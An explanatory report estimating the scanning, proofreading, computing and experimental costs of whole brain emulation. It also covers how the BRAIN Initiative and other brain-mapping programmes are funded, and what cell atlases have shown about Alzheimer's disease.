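Twenty such microscopes would take four years. This scan is only a projection, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, describes it as though someone had carried it out. The memo's figure for a human brain, 190,000 microscope-years, is the same projection multiplied by 2,400.

Collins and colleagues worked from particular machines, and two of their three estimates start from scans that researchers completed.

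| Method | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified transmission electron microscopes, 2020 | 1,500 | 3.6 million | Measured on 1 mm³ |
| 61-beam electron microscope, 2024 | 438 | 1.05 million | Measured on 1 mm³ |
| Faster transmission electron microscopes, 2024 | 140 | 333,000 | Projected from the machines' speed |
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 | Assumed rate of 200 million voxels a second |
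| Expansion microscopy, standard light microscope | 370 | 890,000 | Measured on 0.001 mm³ |
| Expansion microscopy, much faster light microscope | 7 | 16,000 | Assumed combination of two existing systems |

The completed electron microscope scans ran five to nineteen times slower than the memo's 80-year figure implies. The 61-beam scan averaged roughly 70 million voxels a second. A 91-beam machine should be faster, but 200 million voxels a second is the top of the expected range. At 100 million, the human total doubles from 190,000 to 380,000 microscope-years. A 2023 estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues cite falls between those totals, at 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years.

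The memo puts the cost of scanning a human brain by electron microscopy at around $100 billion. Advanced instruments cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each. If each lasted five years, the project would need 38,000 of them, for a total of $19 billion to $380 billion, plus about as much again for maintenance. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that the instruments cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to operate. At that rate the scan would cost at least $1.7 trillion, although a facility this large would presumably pay much less per hour.

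A mouse brain would be far easier to image than a human brain. According to Collins and colleagues, $100 million worth of the faster transmission microscopes could image one in about eight months. The tissue would have to be cut first, which would take more than eight years with a single automated cutting machine of the type they describe.

### What expansion microscopy could save

Expansion microscopy needs only light microscopes, which are cheaper, but it enlarges the sample. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up and might lose information at the cuts.

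LICONN is the most advanced version of expansion microscopy for tracing every neuron in a sample. Its developers expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of the original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take 890,000 microscope-years. LICONN is no faster than electron microscopy, but it uses a standard microscope and its images can also show which molecules are present.

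The memo's figure of 16,000 microscope-years assumes that someone will combine the speed of another system, ExA-SPIM, with LICONN's tissue preparation. According to the memo, ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second, 56 times LICONN's rate, and costs at most $250,000. Its images are far too coarse for tracing every neuron. Combining the two would bring the microscopes' cost to about $4 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues consider such a combination the clear way to speed up the method, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

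The estimate also covers only one pass over the tissue, which can show perhaps four to six kinds of molecule. An emulation that needed twenty kinds would require about four passes, or 64,000 microscope-years.

The AI model Claude wrote most of the memo's appendices, and at least one figure in them is wrong. A one-millimetre block of brain expanded 16-fold is 16 millimetres wide, not 16 centimetres. The gel in the laboratory at any one time would therefore fill less than 30 litres, not 25 to 30 cubic metres. The chemistry would need less space, but the imaging would take just as long.

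### Tracing and proofreading

Modellers cannot use the images until someone has traced the neurons in them. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British health research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome, which means correcting the tracing software's mistakes, might take about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping tools, adapted Wellcome's costs for the whole job: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing the images by computer, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. E11 Bio puts proofreading at more than 95 percent of the total, but this is true only at the top of the range, and the share at the bottom is 86 percent.

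These totals depend on how long it takes to proofread an average neuron. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years works out to a little under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 40 hours for one pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, even when proofreaders correct only the nearby part of its axon. At that rate, the whole brain would take 1.4 million person-years. Pyramidal cells are among the hardest to trace, so the average should be lower, but nobody has proofread enough of a mouse brain to measure it.

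The inflation-adjusted cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Both figures are estimates of the full cost, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, but they come from animals with small neurons. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

He calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require the full cost per neuron to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Starting from $1,000 per neuron, those are 100-fold and 100,000-fold reductions. The 2025 report's summary extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 billion, but nobody has tested whether human neurons would follow the trend.

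AI-based tracing is the main reason to expect costs to keep falling. Google's PATHFINDER, which cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, covers 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that is an hour of a person's time, as the comparison suggests, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. A large project could fund that. A human brain would still take almost nine million person-years, so tracing it requires software that needs practically no human help.

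E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to distinguish. Viruses deliver genes that cause each neuron to produce its own combination of 18 marker proteins, which serves as a barcode. If the software can't follow an axon, it can search for the same barcode further on. In a piece of mouse hippocampus of about 0.01 cubic millimetres, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, E11 Bio hopes to deliver a mouse connectome within five years for $100 million, a hundredth of Wellcome's estimate.

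That price is a target for tools still in development. Zanichelli and colleagues note that one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Using barcodes in a person would be harder still, because neurons have to make the proteins while alive, so the donor would need the viruses before death.

Schons expects proofreading to become almost fully automatic. On that assumption, he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost a few hundred million dollars and, by simple scaling, the first human one about a hundred billion. Yet his optimistic budget for the first complete human emulation is tens of billions. The two figures are compatible only if scanning becomes much cheaper than it is today, and Schons allows for a cost ten times higher.

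### Operations and processors

Once the scan is finished and all the model's parameters are known, a computer running the emulation must update each neuron and synapse many times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed this by choosing two examples. The simpler uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which need 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, at about 3,450 operations per millisecond. Its synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly after use, and each needs about 80 operations per millisecond. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the detailed model requires

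(8.6 × 10^10 · 3.45 × 10^6) + (1.7 × 10^14 · 8 × 10^4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second

Synapses account for 98 percent of the total because there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron. These figures come from counting the operations in the equations. They are reliable for this model, but nobody knows whether the model includes enough detail to behave like a brain.

The memo expresses the total as a number of Nvidia H100 processors, a widely used AI chip. The calculation assumes that each synapse takes up 16 bytes of memory and that the computer reads every synapse 10,000 times per simulated second.

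| Requirement | Human brain | One H100 | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second | 6.7 × 10^13 | 209,000 |
| Memory capacity | 2.7 petabytes | 80 gigabytes | 34,000 |
| Memory transfer | 27 exabytes a second | 3 terabytes a second | 9 million |

Reading the synapses from memory takes about 43 times as many processors as the arithmetic does, so most of the chips' arithmetic units would sit idle, waiting for data. Programmers could keep some of the data closer to those units, but even if this cut the number of processors tenfold, the emulation would still need 900,000.

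Faster chips alone won't solve this. Over the past two decades, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory transfer speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, in a decade arithmetic will be about 240 times faster, but memory transfer only 10 times faster and links between chips 5 times faster.

If a neuron fires once a second, nothing arrives at its outgoing synapses in 9,999 of the 10,000 steps. An "event-driven" program avoids this waste by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how it has changed since the last spike. By the memo's count, each update takes about 100 operations, so at one spike a second the work per synapse falls 800-fold. Memory traffic also falls steeply, and the main constraint becomes having enough memory to hold all the synapses.

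The memo's estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 processors, with a central figure of 20,000. It assumes this method, lower numerical precision and room to store long-term changes in the synapses. The central figure also assumes that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves, which nobody has shown. Schons's calculation uses the simplest kind of neuron and gives 20 processors for a mouse brain and, coincidentally, the same 20,000 for a human brain.

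At $2 per processor-hour, 20,000 processors cost $40,000 an hour, while a senior human expert costs perhaps $200. Running the emulation faster helps only a little, because the model must finish each 0.1-millisecond step before starting the next. At real-time speed, each step must finish within 100 microseconds. The neurons' arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds on 20,000 processors, so the memo estimates a maximum of around five times human speed. Salamon's plan to run emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people would leave 0.1 microseconds per step, but a message between processors takes about 1 microsecond. The plan therefore needs very different hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

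### The rules by which synapses change

Neither of the 2025 report's computing examples includes the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning. The memo estimates that adding these changes to the program would double the memory and roughly double the arithmetic, which is a fairly modest increase. Finding out what rules the changes follow would be harder.

One well-known rule depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse between them strengthens, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse weakens. With Δt as the receiving neuron's spike time minus the sending neuron's, a common form of the rule is

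Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −B · e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

where Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, A and B set the size of the change, and τ is some tens of milliseconds. Simple versions like this one fail when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates, so modellers have added interactions between several spikes or simulated the calcium that enters the cell. Researchers tested such rules mainly with artificial patterns of stimulation. Whether the rules hold for the activity of a brain going about its day is unknown.

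Scans can help estimate a synapse's current strength. Holler and colleagues recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the same cells with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. This partly answers a question that was open in 2008, whether a synapse's structure reveals its strength. But a scan shows only a single moment. To learn how a synapse changes over hours or days, researchers would have to measure it repeatedly, which they can't do with electron or expansion microscopy because both destroy the tissue.

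Small errors in the rules could add up. For example, if a faulty rule made a group of synapses grow by 0.1 percent too much every hour, they would be twice as strong as they should be after a month. Real brains have mechanisms that counteract such drift, and an emulation would need them too. The memo compares the likely result of slightly wrong rules to the effects of long-term drug use, in which a person remains recognisable but their learning, emotions and personality change. The comparison is plausible, since sleep loss and common psychiatric drugs act on the same molecular machinery and alter memory or mood, but it does not show how large an emulation's errors would be.

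The memo gives a rough cost for learning the rules by experiment. Technicians would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a particular way, preserve them after a set time, and measure their molecules. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100.

| Measurements needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 100 million | $5 billion to $10 billion |
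| 10 billion | $500 billion to $1 trillion |

The cost per measurement is a reasonable guess based on laboratory prices. The number of measurements needed is unknown, and it determines whether this work costs much less than the scan or far more. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own fixed rule, but even a hundred million might be too few if the rule also depends on hormones, sleep and what neighbouring cells are doing. Neurons in a dish may also change differently from neurons in a brain.

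Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would avoid experiments in a dish, but it is slower and more expensive. The memo's estimate starts from a simulation of one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite that receives a synapse. Simulating ten seconds of the spine's activity took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Simulating hours of activity and the other important pathways would cost an estimated $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, even on faster chips.

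The field would have to pay for most of this only once if people differ mainly in their wiring and share nearly the same rules. Each new emulation would then need a new scan but not a new set of experiments.

### If advanced AI comes first

Advanced AI could also arrive first and then help to build emulations. Emulation would then not be the first machine intelligence, but it might follow quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a delay of about six months if everything goes right, and more realistically over a year.

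Its author assumes that superintelligent AI would make tracing and proofreading almost free and would design far better experiments and simulations. What remains is physical work, most of which has to happen in order:

1. Researchers learn enough about how neurons and synapses change to build a first working model. If this takes experiments, the cultured neurons need one to three months to mature.
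2. They scan mice, build emulations of them and compare these with living animals. Even at an optimistic two months per attempt, this takes at least several months.
3. They scan a human brain. The chemical preparation takes several weeks however much equipment they have, and the imaging time is the number of microscope-years divided by the number of microscopes.

The six-month figure assumes about $10 billion of equipment, simulations that replace most of the experiments, and success on the first attempt. It is a judgement about an untried process and depends heavily on its inputs, as the imaging step shows. Light microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so $10 billion would buy 40,000 to 57,000 of them. They would finish 16,000 microscope-years of imaging in three and a half to five months, leaving little time for the other steps. The schedule therefore needs cheaper microscopes, which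 mass production might provide. At LICONN's measured speed, the same number of microscopes would take 16 to 22 years.

Someone would also have to manufacture the microscopes. By the memo's figures, the world makes a few hundred research microscopes of this general type a year, so even 16,000 would take decades at the current rate. The memo predicts that factories will expand during the earlier steps, since the instruments are fairly simple. That seems possible for a project with enormous resources, but it adds another task that has to succeed on time.

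Schons also doubts that AI would speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up the computing. Chemistry and physics limit the speed of many steps, and some laboratory skills take years of practice to learn. A superintelligent AI might invent a much faster kind of scanner. Schons thinks this unlikely, because any scanner has to extract petabytes of fine detail from deep inside an opaque organ, but he offers no proof that it is impossible. AI that only matched human researchers would still need time for the intellectual work, so the delay after the first human-level machine could be much longer than a year.

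The memo's guess is that everything the field achieves before advanced AI arrives would shorten the later work by only two weeks to three months, because the AI would redo most of it better.

Testing would be hard to speed up, because researchers have to watch real mice for a month to check that an emulated mouse learns as they do over that time. If the emulation fails, they may need to change the rules and run the comparison again. A human emulation meant to stay sane and recognisable for years would need longer tests than any in the six-month schedule.

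## What governments and foundations pay for when they fund brain mapping

Governments, charities and companies pay for microscopes and tracing software to study disease or basic biology, and in a few cases to improve computers. Almost nobody pays for these tools in order to emulate a brain, so emulation depends on budgets set for other purposes. One of the most important is the BRAIN Initiative, run mainly by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

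### What the BRAIN Initiative promised

In his State of the Union address in February 2013, President Obama said that American scientists were "mapping the human brain to unlock the answers to Alzheimer's". Two months later the White House announced Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies, or BRAIN, with about $100 million for the first year from NIH, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The White House said it hoped to find new ways to "treat, cure, and even prevent brain disorders", and named Alzheimer's, epilepsy and traumatic brain injury.

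The planning report, *BRAIN 2025*, followed in June 2014, written by a working group led by the neuroscientists William Newsome and Cornelia Bargmann. The group wanted tools for learning how the nervous system works "in health and disease". It set seven priorities, including cataloguing cell types, mapping circuits, recording activity, and switching neurons on and off to test what they do. Only the priority on human neuroscience mentioned treating disorders, and none named a particular disease.

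This list covered most of the measurements a modeller needs to emulate a brain. The group asked for $400 million a year from 2016 to 2020 and $500 million a year from 2021 to 2025 to pay for them.

### The budget since 2022

NIH's part of the programme began in 2014 with less than $50 million and grew every year until 2023. The money came from two streams, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. One is the base allocation, which consists of line items in the budgets of ten NIH institutes. The other is funding from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set in advance a different extra payment for each year from 2017 to 2026. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and US fiscal years start on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

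| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027, if the base stays flat | 234 | 0 | 234 |

The Cures Act schedule explains the timing of the cuts but only part of their size. In 2023 the Cures payment rose by $298 million and Congress cut the base by $238 million, so the programme's total funding still grew. The Cures payments then shrank as planned, and Congress left the base at its reduced level. If Congress had kept the base at $468 million, the programme would have had $640 million in 2024 instead of $402 million, and $559 million in 2025 instead of $321 million.

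Congress funded most of NIH in 2025 at the previous year's level. The main exception, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), was a $280 million cut to precision medicine and brain research, in line with the Cures Act schedule. The BRAIN Initiative's share of the cut was $81 million.

From 2022 to 2025 the programme received an average of $506 million a year, almost exactly what the planners had asked for, which makes the fall look less dramatic. But the average is a poor guide to what the money could achieve, because a laboratory can't easily hire people for a peak year and keep them through a trough.

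The Society for Neuroscience's summary, *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), puts the BRAIN Initiative's total for 2026 at $429 million. That was the last year of Cures Act money. In spring 2026, 150 organisations, many of them patient groups, asked Congress for $468 million for 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. A year earlier, supporters had asked for $680 million.

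The House of Representatives' bill for 2027 contains no direct Cures Act funding, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. It would give the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, one of BRAIN's two main institutes, an extra $62 million. Even if all of that went to BRAIN, it would replace less than a third of the missing $195 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on 16 November. That bill would raise NIH's overall budget by $500 million, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). The two chambers have not agreed, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation describes funding levels as unsettled. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December.

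Budget totals don't show all the uncertainty researchers face. NIH's policy of paying for several years of some grants upfront means the same budget supports fewer new projects in the year the policy starts. *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (The Transmitter, September 2026) quotes a former grant recipient who called a month to prepare a new application "crazy."

### Grants for wiring maps

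Only a small part of BRAIN's money goes to connectomes. The main programme, BRAIN CONNECTS (Connectivity Across Scales), aims in the long term to develop methods for mapping the connections of whole mammalian brains. NIH launched it in 2023 with 11 grants worth $150 million over five years. That is about $30 million a year, or 7 percent of BRAIN's 2026 budget.

One of the grants supports a Harvard-led team, with Google as a partner, that is mapping part of the mouse hippocampal region. The health connection is plausible because this region handles memory and Alzheimer's damages it early in people. But the team is mapping a healthy mouse, and the immediate product is a better mapping method.

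Another grant funds a centre at Massachusetts General Hospital that is tracing fibres in human and monkey brains between the cortex and the deep regions where surgeons implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and some psychiatric disorders. Better maps could help surgeons decide where to put the electrodes. They need the routes of bundles and fibres, not every synapse, so the project is closer to clinical use than the Harvard map but less useful for emulation.

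NIH argues that understanding both healthy brains and dysfunction "provides a path to pioneering precision treatments". Its BRAIN Initiative lists CONNECTS and BICAN among the large projects it wants to sustain. BICAN is a network of laboratories making atlases of brain cells, which NIH launched in 2022 with a planned $500 million over five years. At the planned rates, the two projects together cost about $130 million a year, more than half of what BRAIN would have in 2027 if its base funding stayed flat. In that case, NIH would have to slow one of them or stop funding many smaller projects.

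### Europe, China and Japan

Europe's Human Brain Project promised health benefits as well as a simulation of the brain. Its 2012 proposal offered new treatments for brain disease, insight into what makes us human and new kinds of computer. Part of the project was to pool hospital records so that researchers could classify brain diseases by their biology rather than by symptoms alone.

The Human Brain Project's advertised budget of more than a billion euros included money that its planners expected from national governments and other partners. It ended up costing about €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million, an average of €41 million a year. The project's successor, the EBRAINS research platform, received €38 million from the EU for 2024 to 2026, or about €13 million a year. Some countries also contribute, but the EU is now paying for shared data and software on a much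 smaller scale than the plan to simulate a human brain.

China is unusually open about the mixed motives behind its programme. Its planners call the design "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how the brain produces thought. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders, and the other is brain-inspired AI. The government began awarding grants in 2021, and funding was expected to total about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) over five years. Monkeys are important to the programme, both for mapping circuits and for studying disease.

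Japan launched Brain/MINDS (Brain Mapping by Integrated Neurotechnologies for Disease Studies) in 2014. The government planned to spend about 40 billion yen over ten years, much of it on the marmoset, a small monkey whose social life and frontal cortex are more like ours than a mouse's are. Researchers mapped its brain and bred genetically modified animals to study human disorders. A second phase began in 2024 and includes work on "digital brain" models, with dementia and mental illness again among the reasons. Of the current national programmes, it comes closest to funding simulation as a health project.

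### Charities, companies and an intelligence agency

The fly connectomes relied heavily on charities. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute runs the Janelia campus, where researchers mapped half a female fly's brain and later the male's whole central nervous system. Wellcome supported the Cambridge researchers who worked with them. Both charities exist to fund biomedical research, but they give scientists a lot of freedom to study questions with no obvious medical use. At BRAIN's launch in 2013, the Howard Hughes institute pledged at least $30 million a year to related work and the Allen Institute at least $60 million. The Allen Institute began in 2003 with $100 million from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft.

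Google contributes researchers and computing rather than large grants. Its tracing software helps the company's reputation and perhaps its AI research, but the company doesn't sell connectomes.

The most important exception to funding brain mapping for health reasons is MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and produced the best combined map of activity and wiring in a mammal. Most of the original money, about $100 million, came from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, which wanted to learn how the cortex computes in order to improve machine learning. NIH supported some of the later work, and neuroscientists have used the data for other purposes.

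### How the sums compare

BRAIN is a small part of American spending on neuroscience. NIH support for neuroscience-related projects rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, according to The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025). BRAIN's $402 million in 2024 was about 4 percent of that year's total.

Annual federal funding for research on Alzheimer's and other dementias is about $3.9 billion, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *$100 Million Increase for Alzheimer’s and Dementia Research Signed into Law* (2026). Mental health research has no single budget. The closest official figure is the National Institute of Mental Health's budget, which is $2.19 billion for 2026 according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

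| What the money pays for | Approximate amount a year |
|---|---|
| All NIH neuroscience, 2024 | $10.5 billion |
| US federal Alzheimer's and dementia research, 2026 | $3.9 billion |
| National Institute of Mental Health, 2026 | $2.19 billion |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2026 | $429 million |
| BRAIN's cell atlases | $100 million |
| BRAIN CONNECTS | $30 million |
| Emulation itself, worldwide | Perhaps under $100 million |

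The last figure is only a rough calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and that the total is probably below 5,000 even with overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. If each person working directly on emulation costs $200,000 a year, including equipment, the field spends less than $100 million a year. A few expensive microscopes or supercomputers would raise that figure. Still, Congress increased funding for Alzheimer's research by $100 million in 2026 alone, about the same as this estimate for the whole emulation field.

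The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Part of BRAIN's money sits inside the mental health institute's budget, and a study of memory circuits may count towards several diseases. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* says that the agency does not expressly budget by category and that one project can appear in several. This matters politically because a map of the hippocampus can be listed as Alzheimer's research without any money having moved towards or away from patients.

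### Which steps health money covers

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected scanning to depend on research budgets unless someone found medical uses for it. They also listed steps that had almost no sponsors outside emulation research.

That list is now out of date. Software recognises the synapses in every large connectome, since no team could find 125 million of them by hand. It can also predict a fly neuron's neurotransmitter from electron microscope images. Funders paid for these tools because neuroscientists wanted maps. Cell atlases became one of NIH's biggest brain projects. Sandberg and Bostrom had given a reason to expect this when they wrote that even a bare parts list of the brain would be "immensely useful for research", as genomics had been for cell biology.

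Estimating function from images, which was also on the list, has made much less progress, and several other steps are poorly covered too.

| Step towards emulation | What research funders already support | What mostly lacks a large sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | Better probes, microscopes and indicators | Recording nearly every neuron in one animal, over many behaviours |
| Mapping wiring | Fly brains and samples of mouse brain | A whole mouse brain |
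| Tracing and proofreading | Software for ongoing maps | Accuracy high enough for a human brain with almost no human checking |
| Identifying cells and molecules | Large atlases that combine many donors | Molecules, wiring and activity from the same brain |
| Learning how synapses change | Many separate studies of particular synapses | Systematic measurement across cell types and conditions |
| Running and testing a model | Models of particular circuits | A complete model tested neuron by neuron against the animal |

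The gaps have a common cause. Medical researchers usually want to know what sick brains have in common and how they differ from healthy ones, so it makes sense for them to measure one thing in many brains and compare the groups. An emulation needs everything about one brain, or at least a set of measurements that fit together as if they came from one. Many good studies of different mice may therefore help psychiatrists a great deal without showing a modeller how to combine the results.

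Measuring the responses of every neuron in a worm would cost far less than mapping a mouse connectome, and the staged plan for emulation depends on something like it. But a complete worm emulation would not obviously help anyone with schizophrenia, so the step that matters most to emulation is hard to defend to a health agency.

The usual form of grant adds to the problem. University laboratories need each project to produce papers and trained students, but emulation needs people who will run the same pipeline for years, fix its faults and combine the results. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call for focused research organisations and specialised start-ups with reliable long-term funding. These would help with coordination, but they would still need funders who want the result enough to pay for it.

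Cost also limits how much of emulation health budgets can fund. At the Wellcome-based estimate of $8 billion to $22 billion, a mouse connectome would cost as much as two to six years of all US federal Alzheimer's research. No health agency is likely to pay that for a map of a healthy mouse. At E11 Bio's target of $100 million, the map would cost about as much as nine days of that research, and the medical case would be easy to make. A human scan at $100 billion would take more than 25 years of the Alzheimer's budget.

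Health funding could plausibly take emulation as far as a mouse map if costs keep falling. The argument is much weaker for human brains. Emulating a person requires a complete map of a single brain, but researchers studying disease would want samples from many brains, some of them sick. They would have little reason to map one healthy brain completely before collecting those samples.

### The dispute over priorities

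Critics of the emphasis on basic neuroscience make their strongest case in psychiatry. Thomas Insel directed the National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015 and helped set up BRAIN. In a 2017 interview he estimated that the institute had spent about $20 billion in his time there, much of it on neuroscience and genetics. He thought this research had produced impressive papers but had not "moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery. In 2016 the psychiatrist John Markowitz complained that the institute was neglecting clinical research, such as trials of psychotherapy, that could help patients sooner.

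People with dementia and their families have a similar claim on the money. The Alzheimer's Impact Movement, which lobbies for research and care, estimates that care for people with dementia cost the United States $409 billion in 2026. Research funding is less than 1 percent of that. A better way to support carers or delay admission to a nursing home could be very valuable, even without any new knowledge about synapses.

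The opposing argument is that treatments have stalled because researchers don't understand the diseases. Steven Hyman, Insel's predecessor as permanent director, made this case in 2012, after several large drug companies had cut back their psychiatric research. Most psychiatric drugs still worked through mechanisms discovered by accident in the 1950s. Companies could produce variations on these drugs, but they had few new targets and no good animal models to test them in. More clinical trials can't help much if there is nothing new to try. When the American Brain Coalition asked Congress for more BRAIN money in 2026, its board chair, Jennifer French, argued more simply that "the research that's done today turns into treatments for tomorrow".

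Neuroscientists are divided over what their field should prioritise. When The Transmitter asked about the next ten years, as many respondents wanted a shift towards treatments as wanted more work on basic problems such as circuits, intelligence and natural behaviour. Most favoured a balance between big projects and small laboratories. They saw the value of large teams for cell atlases, but some thought that support for small groups was key to creativity.

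Both arguments have merit, but they apply less well to connectomics than to neuroscience in general. Insel was criticising billions of dollars of spending, while CONNECTS costs about $30 million a year. Giving all of that to the mental health institute would increase its budget by 1.4 percent. Giving the institute all of BRAIN's funding would increase its budget by about 20 percent, which might well make a noticeable difference to patients, but most of BRAIN isn't connectomics.

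Hyman's argument also has a gap, because it shows that medicine needs more basic knowledge but not that a synapse-level map is the kind it needs. Genetics, studies of diseased tissue or better measurements in living patients might reveal more per dollar. To justify a large map on health grounds, its supporters would have to name a medical question that it can answer and a cheaper method can't.

The end of the Cures Act money makes the competition more direct. That money was a supplement, so cutting BRAIN would not have freed it for patients' other needs. The Senate's bill for 2026 would have split it equally between the neurological and mental health institutes, giving each $97.5 million, according to *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations. From 2027 BRAIN relies on the institutes' ordinary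 budgets. The House bill would keep the mental health institute's budget flat, so the institute could replace its share of the lost money only by taking it from something else.

### Whether health is the real motive

A sceptic could say that scientists wanted to record and map brains, and talked about Alzheimer's to sell the work to legislators who wanted cures. The history gives this reading some support. BRAIN grew partly out of a 2012 proposal called the Brain Activity Map, which aimed to record every spike from every neuron in a circuit. The proposal mentioned medical benefits, but the scientific goal shaped the plan. Obama's line about Alzheimer's came the following year.

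NIH's choices after the 2025 cut also suggest that it doesn't see BRAIN mainly as a direct route to therapies. The projects it singled out for protection were cell atlases, wiring maps, tools for reaching particular cells and a programme on how the brain controls behaviour, none of which is a treatment for a disease.

NIH has said consistently since the planning report that better tools are the best way to help patients, and people can sincerely believe this. Other parts of the agency already run clinical trials. The initiative's supporters can cite clinical work such as brain stimulators that adjust to a patient's brain activity, although these did not come from connectomes. Funders with other motives have often been open about them. IARPA said it wanted better machine learning, and China lists brain-inspired AI beside medicine. This openness makes it less likely that the health programmes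 are a cover for emulation or AI.

Official documents show what a funder promised and which projects it paid for, but not what scientists privately hoped for or whether Congress would have funded the same work without the mention of Alzheimer's.

People who want emulation have also changed the reasons they give for it. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed reasons ranging from neuroscience and economics to back-up copies of people, but did not include treating disease. The 2025 report includes a medical reason, the rapid testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments. This may be because emulation became more realistic as models improved, or because funding is available for medicine. But the Fieldcrest Foundation, which paid for the 2025 report, is not a health agency, so Zanichelli and colleagues had no obvious need to please a medical sponsor.

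The 2027 budget may be the best evidence of how seriously Congress takes the health case for brain mapping. In 2026 legislators added $100 million for Alzheimer's research and only $4 million to BRAIN's base. But they had little reason to give BRAIN more, because the Cures Act already scheduled a $104 million increase for it. The Act schedules no payment for 2027, so if legislators believe that mapping the brain is how medicine will find answers to Alzheimer's, they will have to replace the $195 million themselves.

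## What brain mapping and modelling have done for Alzheimer's disease and mental illness

Alzheimer's researchers use cell atlases more directly than any other product of the brain-mapping programmes. BRAIN-funded laboratories catalogued the cells of healthy human brains, and other teams now use the catalogue to work out which cells the disease destroys.

### Cells that disappear early

In Alzheimer's disease, clumps of the protein amyloid-beta, called plaques, form between neurons, and tangles of another protein, tau, form inside them. Pathologists had tracked these deposits for decades but knew much less about which types of cell die and when.

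Gabitto, Travaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated multimodal cell atlas of Alzheimer's disease*, studied 84 brains in Seattle, donated by people who died at an average age of 88. Nine of the brains had no Alzheimer's changes, and 42 had severe ones. The team collected 3.4 million cell nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus, an area involved in language and memory for meanings, and used gene activity to sort them into 139 types. Of these, 125 came from BRAIN's reference atlas, and the team added 14 types or states of non-neuronal cell that the atlas didn't cover.

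Nobody can sample the same person's brain every few years, so the researchers reconstructed the course of the disease from different people. They used software to measure deposits and cells in stained tissue, then gave each donor a score from 0 to 1 for how far the disease had advanced. The disease appears to have two phases when the brains are arranged by score. In the first, deposits build up slowly and people can still think normally, but some of the inhibitory neurons that make the signalling molecule somatostatin are already disappearing. In the second, plaques and tangles increase exponentially, excitatory neurons and other inhibitory neurons become scarcer, and mental abilities decline.

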